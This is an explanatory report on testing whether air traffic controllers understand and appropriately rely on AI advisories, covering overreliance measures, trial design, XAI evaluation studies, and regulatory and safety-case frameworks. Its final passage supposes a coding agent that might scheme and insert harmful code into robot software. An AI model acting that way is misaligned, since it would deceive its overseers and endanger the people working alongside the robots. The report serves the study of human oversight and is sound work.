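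The time limit suits the controller's situation well. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer also raises acceptance, so the test works only if the judges follow the rule strictly. To check this, Saralajew and colleagues suggest mixing in tasks with known answers. They had not yet run the experiment with explanations when they published. The experiment also would not test whether the lead expert understands how the system works, because the expert doesn't know a system is involved.

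### Grading Hawk and Falcon like trainees

In January 2026, the Bluebird researchers published a test much closer to air traffic control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assessed Hawk and Falcon with exercises from the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. The course follows requirements set by the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

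Each program controlled traffic in three 30-minute simulations that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched, wrote a report and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. A program had to be satisfactory in all four to pass.

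| Program and date of test | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The safety standard requires Falcon to ensure that aircraft would stay 5 miles apart even if nobody gave another instruction. Falcon kept them 5 miles apart in every exercise, but the assessor found several situations in which it had not met this standard.

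To check whether the grades were consistent, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and others by the programs. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The instructors agreed as closely about the programs' runs as about the trainees' runs.

The exercises test Hawk's competence. No controller had to rely on Hawk, predict it or correct it, and Carvell and colleagues exclude communication and human factors from the test. The instructors did form views about how the programs reached their decisions. One commented that "it appeared that conflicting traffic was known", but nobody checked this against what the program had calculated. The researchers could test understanding by stopping the exercises at intervals and asking instructors what Hawk will do next and why. They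 could also insert bad instructions and count how many the instructors catch.

### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a decision when it is wrong, so the simplest measure of it is the share of wrong advisories that operators accept. But a controller who accepts a bad turn might have chosen the same turn herself, so to find out whether the advice caused the mistake, researchers also need to know what people do without it. In the experiments with flats, the group that estimated prices without a model showed this.

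When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the "weight of advice":

weight = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If the controller plans a 10-degree turn, the system advises 20 degrees and she settles on 15, she has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. A high weight is good only when the advice is right, so researchers should calculate it separately for right and wrong advice.

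A test needs to measure how often operators accept right and wrong advice separately, as a hypothetical trial of the turn advisory shows. Of 1,000 advisories, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Without explanations, controllers accept 70% of the right advisories and 20% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

| Of 1,000 advisories | Without explanations | With explanations |
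|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted | 630 | 810 |
| Wrong advisories rejected | 80 | 50 |
| Correct responses | 710 (71%) | 860 (86%) |
| Wrong advisories followed | 20 | 50 |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 1.37 | 1.28 |

With explanations, the share of correct responses rises from 71% to 86%, but the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 50%. Reporting only the share of correct responses would make the explanations look like a great success. Because nine out of ten advisories are right, that share mostly measures how willing people are to accept advisories. Accepting every advisory would score 90%, better than either group. If fewer than 60% of the advisories were right, the same behaviour would make the explanations look harmful.

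The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), separates the ability to tell right from wrong advice from the general tendency to accept. Suppose that each advisory gives the controller an impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts it if the impression is good enough. Right advisories make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong advisories look better than some right ones. If both kinds vary along bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A controller who can't tell them apart at all has a d′ of 0. The formula is

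d′ = z(share of right advisories accepted) − z(share of wrong advisories accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, because half of the curve lies on each side of the peak. Without explanations, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37. With them, it is 1.282 − 0 = 1.28.

A difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance, even with 1,000 advisories in each condition. So the controllers are about as good at telling right advice from wrong as they were before, and the explanations have mainly made them more willing to accept advisories, whether right or wrong. This might be worthwhile in some jobs. Per 1,000 advisories, the controllers reject 180 fewer right ones and follow 30 more wrong ones, so the explanations do harm overall if following a wrong advisory is more than six times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it usually will be in air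 traffic control.

Reporting only d′ would also be a mistake, because it hardly changes while the number of wrong advisories followed rises from 20 to 50. Readers need the acceptance rates for both right and wrong advisories. These rates also show how far the controllers are from the working definition's invented standard of accepting 95% of sound advisories and rejecting 99% of unsound ones. Meeting that standard takes a d′ of about 4. With a d′ of 1.28, controllers could reject 99% of the wrong advisories only by also rejecting about 85% of the right ones.

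### Designing a sound trial

A trial of the turn advisory should use controllers who are qualified for the airspace and have had as much training on the system as real users would. They should handle the traffic of a typical busy hour and have about 30 seconds for each advisory. Students with no other tasks may read a message that a working controller would skip.

The designers should assign controllers at random to three groups that see the same traffic and the same advice:

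- One group gets the advice alone.
- Another gets the advice with an empty explanation, such as "The system has assessed the traffic and selected the most suitable turn". It should look like a real explanation and be about as long, but contain nothing that anyone could check.
- The third gets the advice with the real explanation.

The designers need the group that gets empty explanations to tell whether people respond to a message's content or just to its presence. If empty explanations raise acceptance as much as real ones do, the effect is mostly reassurance. Comparing separate groups over the same period also keeps the effect of practice from being mistaken for a benefit of the explanations, as may have happened in Hase and Bansal's experiment. A fourth group with no advisory system would show how many mistakes the advice itself causes.

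The trial must include wrong advisories, and these should have several causes. If every error is a missing voice clearance and every message mentions B's assumed heading, the trial will make the explanation look better than it is. It should also include errors that the message doesn't reveal, such as an outdated map. Experienced instructors should agree beforehand on which advisories are wrong. The grading of Hawk and Falcon suggests they will disagree about some, and it is better to leave those out. If a controller rejects a wrong turn but gives an unsafe instruction instead, the designers should count this as a failure.

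The hardest choice is how many wrong advisories to include. To show with 95% confidence that controllers catch at least 99% of them, the trial needs about 300 wrong advisories even if nobody misses one (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05). If one advisory in 200 is wrong, as in the earlier example, each group needs about 60,000 advisories, or 1,200 shifts at 50 a shift. Making one in 20 wrong cuts this to 120 shifts, but controllers may become more suspicious than they are at work, and the trial would then overestimate how many errors they catch. A pass mark of 95% needs only 59 wrong advisories without a miss, or about 24 shifts at one in 20. These figures assume that the judgements are independent, so ten controllers who make 30 judgements each provide less evidence than 300 who make one each.

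The designers should set and publish the pass mark and scoring rules before the trial, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their hypotheses. Otherwise, a manufacturer that hoped for fewer missed errors but found more could instead report a rise in correct responses. Operators should have to pass separately on accepting right advice, rejecting wrong advice and predicting what the system will do, with prediction tested in its own sessions. A high score on one should not make up for a low score on another.

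## Why has no standard test been widely accepted?

A trial with qualified controllers, planted errors and a pass mark set in advance would be demanding, and few studies of explainable AI are nearly as rigorous. Most papers in the field report no test with people.

### How little gets tested

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to count the papers that tested their methods with people. The team, which includes the lead researchers of both experiments on temporal logic, worked with a librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read them and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54%) had tested a method with people, which is only 0.7% of all the papers found. The team had expected 30 or 40%, according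 to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

The 0.7% figure depends heavily on the search terms. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed papers that mentioned their experiments only in the main text. It also required a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" would not have counted. The figure also rests on the assumption that none of the other 18,001 papers tested anyone. Suh and her team accept that the search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

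Other counts are higher. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's search found. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 from January 2012 to July 2022, 84 of them from 2021 alone. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included tests with users.

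Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model read the papers, and it agreed with them on 22 of the 25 answers they checked. That 12% error rate is large compared with a share of 11%, so this figure is rough too. The true share is probably between a few percent and 20%, depending on which papers one includes.

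Many of the tests researchers do run are weak. Of Suh's 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used college students, even where the intended users were pilots or doctors, and some had only two or three experts. Some asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether people found the method explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of their 607 papers lacked safeguards such as a baseline for comparison or placebo explanations, like the empty messages in the proposed trial of the turn advisory. The participants and settings in these studies also bore little resemblance to the real ones.

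Researchers often skip even the checks that need no participants. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers that applied a model to a practical problem and called it explainable. In 81% of them, nobody had evaluated the explanations at all. Most of these papers had used LIME or SHAP, another popular method of scoring how much each input contributed.

### What should a test measure?

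Researchers disagree about what a test should measure, which makes it hard to agree on one. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar about reusable experiments, where Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications. He found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems, with overlapping meanings and several names for the same thing. He also distinguished between understanding the explanation, the output and the model. A controller could pass tests of the first two, by understanding the message about aircraft B and seeing why a left turn makes sense, yet have no idea how the system chooses turns.

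Researchers do not agree even about individual types of explanation. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, are among the most common, but *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues) finds no consensus on what they are for.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition can matter. In its experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve was a random line with a peak or dip added, and its class depended on which was added. The random line had peaks and dips of its own, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

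Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could say that the AI used peaks and dips. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. A prediction test with a pass mark of 80% would pass all 23, but a test that required people to state the rule would fail 11 of them. Some of the 11 may have understood more than they could say, because a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words.

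Agreeing on a definition would not make test results apply generally. Mainali and Weber describe a consensus that explanations depend on the user, the field and the task. Changing only the task can change which explanation helps most, as it did between the wine and mushroom tasks.

It is safest to test the intended users on their own work, but the result then applies mainly to them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes such a study, in which fraud analysts judged real past online purchases. Explanations did not improve their decisions. A company that employs fraud analysts can use that result, but it is weak evidence about controllers, who have different knowledge and less time.

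### Tests that disagree

Which explanation does best can also depend on the test. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared making a decision with predicting what the AI will decide, a common substitute for real work. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time.

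One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 different people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Everyone who got explanations saw both kinds.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
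|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meal: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The accuracy of people's predictions gave no hint that one kind would help them catch more errors. Their preferences reversed between the two experiments, and the people making real decisions preferred the kind that left them worse at catching errors. A designer who asked these users which explanation to keep would have chosen the wrong one. (The people in the prediction task happened to prefer the better one.)

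Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People have to study the AI's explanations to predict its decisions, but when judging a meal they can accept its advice without reading the explanations. The researchers also had 11 people judge meals while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eleven people are too few to settle this, but the result is a reason for caution about the sessions with Hawk and Falcon, where controllers also thought aloud. Controllers working in silence might look at the marks on the display less carefully.

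The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. But when the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up, they got the same main results.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) found a similar disagreement in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, which compared three ways of making saliency maps in a study of 166 people. Questionnaires showed no difference in trust or satisfaction among the three methods. Grad-CAM most improved people's abilities, such as estimating how often the model would be right, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures, which need no participants.

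Some of this disagreement is harmless, because satisfaction and the ability to catch errors are different things and a standard could require a separate result for each. Disagreement between tests meant to measure the same thing is more serious. Moshkovitz and colleagues give faithfulness as an example. One test scrambles the model and checks whether the explanation changes, another alters the inputs that the explanation marks as important, and a third retrains the model without those inputs. An explanation method can pass one test and fail another, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is faithful.

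### No record of the true reasons

These faithfulness tests are harder to judge because learned models usually provide no record of their true reasons to compare an explanation with. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the curves with a rule they wrote themselves instead of an AI. They therefore knew the right explanation and could move the heatmap away from it by set amounts.

| Overlap between the heatmap and the right place | Correct predictions |
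|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People did clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, and about as badly at 55% as at 70%. The experiment could not show whether lowering correctness from 100% to 85% made a real difference. Even with fully correct heatmaps, more than half of the people scored below 80% on a test where guessing would score 50%. So a high score for faithfulness would not guarantee that users understand the system, even if researchers could measure faithfulness perfectly.

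Others have looked for ways to test explanations without a record. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes checking how well the inputs that an explanation marks as most important can predict the model's output. This could mislead when inputs tend to vary together. If the geometry usually favours a left turn, B's position will predict the advice well, even for a version of the system that turns traffic left by default. *How can we trust opaque systems* (2025) argues that explanation methods should at least be consistent, both internally and with each other. Checking this would expose some bad methods, but it would miss any that agree with each other and are all wrong.

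The lack of a record of the system's true reasons is a smaller obstacle to testing operators than to testing explanation methods. Researchers need only the system's output to test whether a controller can predict its advice. They can test whether she catches its errors by using the simulated traffic to work out which advice was unsafe. They need the system's true reasons only if they also want to know whether its explanations are faithful.

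### Scarce experts and few rewards

Tests with ordinary volunteers can be cheap. Baer and colleagues paid 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total, and the volunteers in Buçinca's two main experiments received less than $1,000 altogether. Controllers would cost far more, and their employer would have to give them time off from their normal work.

There may also be too few qualified operators to test. Kares and colleagues calculated that they needed 174 people to have a good chance of detecting a small to medium difference between their three groups. A block of airspace may not have that many qualified controllers. Testing each controller on more cases would only partly make up for this.

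Many researchers skip even the cheap tests, so cost probably doesn't fully explain the lack of a standard. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) attributes the problem to the publishing culture in AI, which discourages researchers from writing up large studies of existing methods because they offer no new method, especially if the existing ones fail. A standard test would need many such studies, including those in which the methods fail.

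### Systems that change after the test

Retraining a model can make both controllers' understanding of it and earlier test results out of date. The system may behave differently even though the messages look the same. Even if the system improves, controllers may reject good advice because they remember an old fault. Hawk's grades improved so much in seven months that the earlier ones no longer described the program.

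Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection to their position that models change so quickly that research on explaining them has to keep up, even before its foundations are ready. They reply that foundations include goals and ways of evaluating that could also apply to later methods. This seems right for the design of a test, but its results will still become outdated. How quickly is uncertain, because it depends on how often people's understanding of one version carries over to the next.

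### Scores that persuasion can raise

A developer can improve some scores without improving anyone's understanding. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations will raise users' satisfaction, whatever the explanation's quality or correctness. If so, showing that people prefer an explanation to none is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Explanations seem to raise trust less reliably. According to Kares and colleagues, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations increased trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanation or a placebo.

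In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues describe, people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias as when explanations revealed it. Baer's participants also overestimated their own understanding. With the two worst heatmaps, they predicted little better than chance, but 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

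These results are a strong reason not to use ratings to decide whether a system passes. A manufacturer that needed high ratings could get them by making its messages friendlier and more confident. Objective tests are harder to exploit, but a manufacturer would eventually learn a fixed set of questions, and could then train controllers on those questions or write messages specifically to answer them.

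### Could one test work for everyone?

One argument that a single test is impossible is that different users need different explanations. Suppose researchers score two explanations of a turn from 0 to 10. A one-line message scores 9 with controllers and 3 with accident investigators, while a full record of the calculation scores 4 with controllers and 9 with investigators. Any single score that ranks one explanation above the other is wrong for one of the groups. Averaging gives the message 6 and the record 6.5, so controllers would get the explanation that serves them worse. More participants or better statistics would not help, because both groups' scores are already correct.

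This argument is convincing against one universal score but much weaker against a shared testing method. Drug trials measure different outcomes for different diseases, but they share rules about control groups, random assignment and stating the main outcome in advance. In SAGAT, researchers freeze a simulation and ask participants about the situation. They also follow the same steps for every job, but write new questions for each one.

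The opposite view is that the field has neglected the work. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. Of the 617 papers they reviewed, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined the goal. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Common reasons for choosing a method were ease of use (53%) and popularity (47%), while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. The survey sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The review of papers also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where studies with users are more common.

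Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that standards may emerge from experience with many methods, as theory did in deep learning. They argue that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because people could see predictions improving, and that explainability has no such signal. Suh and colleagues respond to the objection that human participants are biased and hard to recruit. They point out that researchers test AI models on datasets that are also biased and took a long time to collect. The comparison is only partly fair, because anyone can reuse a dataset, while each new explanation needs new participants.

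The two sides are closer than they first appear. Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a single universal benchmark, because real tasks and users vary. They want each evaluation to state its task, its users and what counts as success. They also suggest using automatic measures once researchers have checked them against people's performance on that task. *How can we trust opaque systems* likewise proposes benchmarks for each field, but combines them with general standards of credibility and less reliance on human evaluation. That reduction seems premature for operators, given that more than half of Baer's participants with fully correct heatmaps still predicted poorly.

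If a single test is impossible in principle, rankings of explanations should keep differing from one job to another even as studies improve. If neglect is the main problem, results should agree more as researchers adopt the same definitions and procedures, at least for similar users doing similar work. There is little evidence on either prediction because, as one speaker at Stumpf and colleagues' seminar noted, researchers rarely repeat each other's experiments. The reversal between wines and mushrooms fits the first prediction. Buçinca's repeated experiments and those on the prices of flats give some support to the second, since the main results held up when the same team ran nearly the same task again. This evidence suggests that a universal score is unattainable, but a standard for one job, such as advising controllers on turns, seems achievable, though nobody has finished one.

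### What could a shared protocol fix?

A shared protocol would be a set of rules for designing and reporting tests, with details that researchers would fill in for each job. It could remove some of the obstacles but only reduce others.

| Obstacle | What the protocol could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed definition | A statement of which abilities the test measures | Disputes about which abilities matter most |
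| Results limited to one user and task | The intended users, doing realistic work | A separate test for each job |
| Tests that disagree | Tests on the real decision, with a separate result for each ability | Conflicting measures of faithfulness |
| No record of true reasons | Planted errors with known causes | Uncertainty about why an opaque model decided as it did |
| Scarce experts | The same cases and scoring everywhere, so that organisations can combine results | The cost of experts' time |
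| Systems that change | A list of changes that make a new test necessary | Changes whose effects nobody expects |
| Persuasive messages | Placebo explanations, and no pass based on ratings | Messages written to suit a familiar test |

The first and last obstacles should be the easiest to reduce, because researchers need only decide what to measure, report it, and not treat approval of an explanation as evidence of understanding. Makers of medical devices already test usability for specified users and uses, so a standard doesn't have to produce one result that holds for everyone. The missing record is the hardest obstacle, because rules about testing cannot reveal what happens inside a model.

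Combining results could also make expert trials more practical. To meet a pass mark of 95%, controllers must catch 59 wrong advisories without a miss. If ten air traffic services each supplied six controllers, and each controller judged one wrong advisory among 20, the services would have 60 independent judgements of wrong advisories, and no controller would need to spend more than half a shift. But the services would have to use the same version of the system and cases that were equally difficult in each airspace. A combined pass could still hide one service where controllers do worse, because six judgements are far too few to reveal the difference.

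## What do regulators and safety assessors accept as evidence?

Regulators can't wait for researchers to agree on a protocol. If a manufacturer finished the turn advisory tomorrow, someone would have to decide whether controllers may use it. The rules for such decisions cover design and documentation in some detail but contain very little about what an operator must be able to do.

The table lists four documents on AI systems and, for comparison, the procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends for medical devices.

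| Document | Who has to act | Status | Test with users | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | None named | None |
| EU aviation agency's guidance on AI | Companies seeking approval | Guidance | No single test | None |
| IEEE 7001 | Designers who adopt it | Voluntary standard | None; assessors check features | A level from 0 to 5, for features only |
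| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Voluntary guidance | None required | None |
| FDA guidance on human factors | Makers of medical devices | Guidance | Users carry out critical tasks | No fixed number |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 sets out the duties of the provider, usually the manufacturer, to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. RGPD's *Article 13* requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, identifies the items in these instructions that concern explaining the output. The Act qualifies such items with "where applicable", so the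 provider of a system that can't explain its output may be able to argue that they don't apply.

The air traffic service, not the controller, is the deployer of the turn advisory. So a long manual in the service's office might satisfy Article 13 even if the controller's screen showed only "Turn A left 20 degrees".

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to her. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated in July 2026, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

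- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt

Article 14 overlaps with the working definition of understandability but leaves out prediction. Its weakness is the word "enable", because a controller with a clear display and a reject button is able to override a bad turn but may not recognise one. She can also know about overreliance and still accept bad advice. Article 14 names no test that would detect either problem.

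Other parts of the Act don't fill the gap. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but lets them choose the metrics. Deployers must choose competent and trained people for oversight and support their staff's "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has stated since July 2026 that deployers need not guarantee any specific level of AI literacy in any individual.

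No single pass mark would suit everything the Act covers, from recruitment software to power grids. Its drafters left the technical detail to standards, but these are late. The Omnibus cites their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws.

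Even then, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to the turn advisory, because the Act leaves aviation to its own legislation. Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, and the Omnibus extends it to seven more articles of the aviation regulation.

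The new definition covers any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The turn advisory meets both conditions. A manufacturer could not avoid the definition by calling it a fuel-saving aid, since a wrong turn could still cause a collision. But "taking into account" is a loose duty, so the Commission could require a test of controllers' understanding or simply repeat that they must be able to interpret the output.

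### Guidance for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail, dividing explainability into three kinds: for developers, for end users during operations, and for the people who govern and maintain the system afterwards (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*). The second kind, operational explainability, is the one that matters to a controller.

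EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) sets objectives for companies that seek approval. Explanations should be clear and valid. Their level of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, their timing should suit the urgency of the situation, and users should be able to request more. Users should also be able to judge from the explanation whether the decision is appropriate, an objective that is especially relevant to this report.

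An applicant could demonstrate this with the kind of trial described earlier, in which controllers judge sound and unsound advisories. But the objectives are qualitative, so a company might also claim to have met them because five controllers said they were satisfied with its messages, and EASA would have to decide whether that was enough. In November 2025 the agency began a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which are not binding until EASA adopts them.

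Such a decision has little precedent. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) says that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development. It proposes assessing a system in ten areas, including safety, human factors, liability and efficiency, and rating each as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. Its example is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which helps controllers put aircraft in order.

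An assessor may accept a tolerable result in one area in view of the results in others. This is reasonable for a choice between a little more fuel and a little more delay. It is riskier where controllers' understanding is only tolerable, because gains in efficiency don't prevent an unsound turn. Stroeve and colleagues stress that safety depends on how the AI interacts with people and other systems, so an assessor can't establish it by examining the AI alone.

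### Two voluntary standards

IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 (none) to 5. It has a separate scale for each group of people, including users, accident investigators and the bodies that certify safety. These are the levels for users, with possible versions for the turn advisory:

| Level | What users get | In the turn advisory |
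|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information on general principles, with example scenarios | A manual |
| 2 | Interactive training | Practice in a simulator |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done | "Why left 20 degrees?" |
| 4 | On request, what the system would do in a given situation | "What if B were 1,000 feet higher?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs and situation | Reasons that appear when she needs them |

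An assessor can check fairly objectively whether each feature exists, which is a major advantage over "sufficiently transparent", but checking whether the answers are true is much harder. The standard defines transparency as transferring honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision. The version of the advisory that turns traffic left from habit, while a separate program writes explanations about geometry, should therefore fail. But the assessor would discover this only by testing whether the explanations are faithful, and researchers have no agreed way to do that.

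A higher level doesn't guarantee that users will catch more errors either. In the experiments with New York flats, people who could see the model's weights corrected its worst mistake less than people who could not. The levels are best treated as describing what the designer has provided.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, is less prescriptive. It sets out what different groups may want from explanations and which methods could provide it, from a system's design to its retirement. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing, or when they expect agreement on a full international standard only later. Explainability seems to fit that description, since researchers disagree about what to measure.

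### How medical devices are tested

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors is a more concrete model, and the international standard IEC 62366-1 is similar. Suppose a company has developed a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein.

1. The company identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Setting the dose is one.
2. It recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Hospital nurses and patients at home would be separate groups.
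3. It trains them as it would train real users, then leaves a gap of at least an hour so that they forget some of what they learned.
4. The participants use the final design in realistic conditions, without help. Observers record errors, near misses and difficulties. They use questions to check knowledge that they can't observe in action, such as whether a nurse understood a warning.
5. The company interviews the participants about what went wrong and analyses the causes. It then changes the design and tests again, or argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

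There is no fixed pass mark because errors differ so much in severity. One participant setting ten times the intended dose may justify redesigning the screen, while three struggling to silence a reminder may not.

Testing 15 users is a good way to reveal common problems. If a problem affects one user in five, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will encounter it (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If it affects one user in 100, the chance is only 14%. When none of the 15 makes an error, the company can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 18%. The test is therefore mainly useful for finding design faults, not for measuring error rates precisely.

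For the turn advisory, the critical tasks would include rejecting an unsound turn and giving a safe instruction instead. Fifteen controllers would handle realistic traffic, and the interviews could be particularly valuable for finding out why a controller accepted a bad turn. One may have forgotten B's new heading, in which case she needs a reminder on the screen. Another may have remembered the heading but believed that the system had it too, which means she misunderstood what information reaches the system.

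A controller could pass the test by watching her radar and ignoring the system, so the manufacturer would still need a separate prediction test. Unlike the right dose on a pump, which is known in advance, the right response to an advisory depends on whether the advice is sound, so the manufacturer would have to include some wrong advice in the test. It would probably include only the kinds that its risk analysis had identified.

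Even so, the medical procedure avoids much of the argument about how to define understanding, because manufacturers and regulators can watch a nurse set a dose without agreeing on a definition first.

### Arguing that understanding is sufficient

Safety assessors in several industries rely on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks a main claim, such as "the turn advisory is safe enough for this airspace", into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. Assessors look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For example, a trial that used only quiet traffic would be inadequate evidence for a claim about busy hours.

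Bloomfield traces the practice to a principle he generalises from British nuclear regulation: people who approve a system should understand its risks well enough to decide and to accept responsibility. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers had this understanding. He worries that it no longer is, because teams are under pressure to work faster and AI tools can produce fluent arguments that nobody has thought through.

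He proposes two additional documents. An Understanding Basis is an argument that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. It shows how the account connects to evidence, which simplifications it contains and why they are true enough for the purpose, following Elgin's account of understanding. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person writes down what they personally understand, so that others can challenge it.

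Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked out both documents in detail in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The personal statement's main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The person must support this claim for the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of this decision over others.

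No one person can check every part of a large system, so the statement separates "direct grasp" from "warranted deference". Someone with direct grasp can reconstruct and defend a part of the argument. In warranted deference, they rely on someone else and explain why that is justified.

The statement also includes a register of things the person doesn't understand. For each entry, they say how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on it. A manager may not know how a neural network works internally and may not need to. But if her decision depends on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, justify relying on someone who does, or decline to decide.

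### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. The agent could make dangerous mistakes, or it might scheme and insert harmful code. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts who build the argument and the managers who decide, with support from a research leader and Bloomfield.

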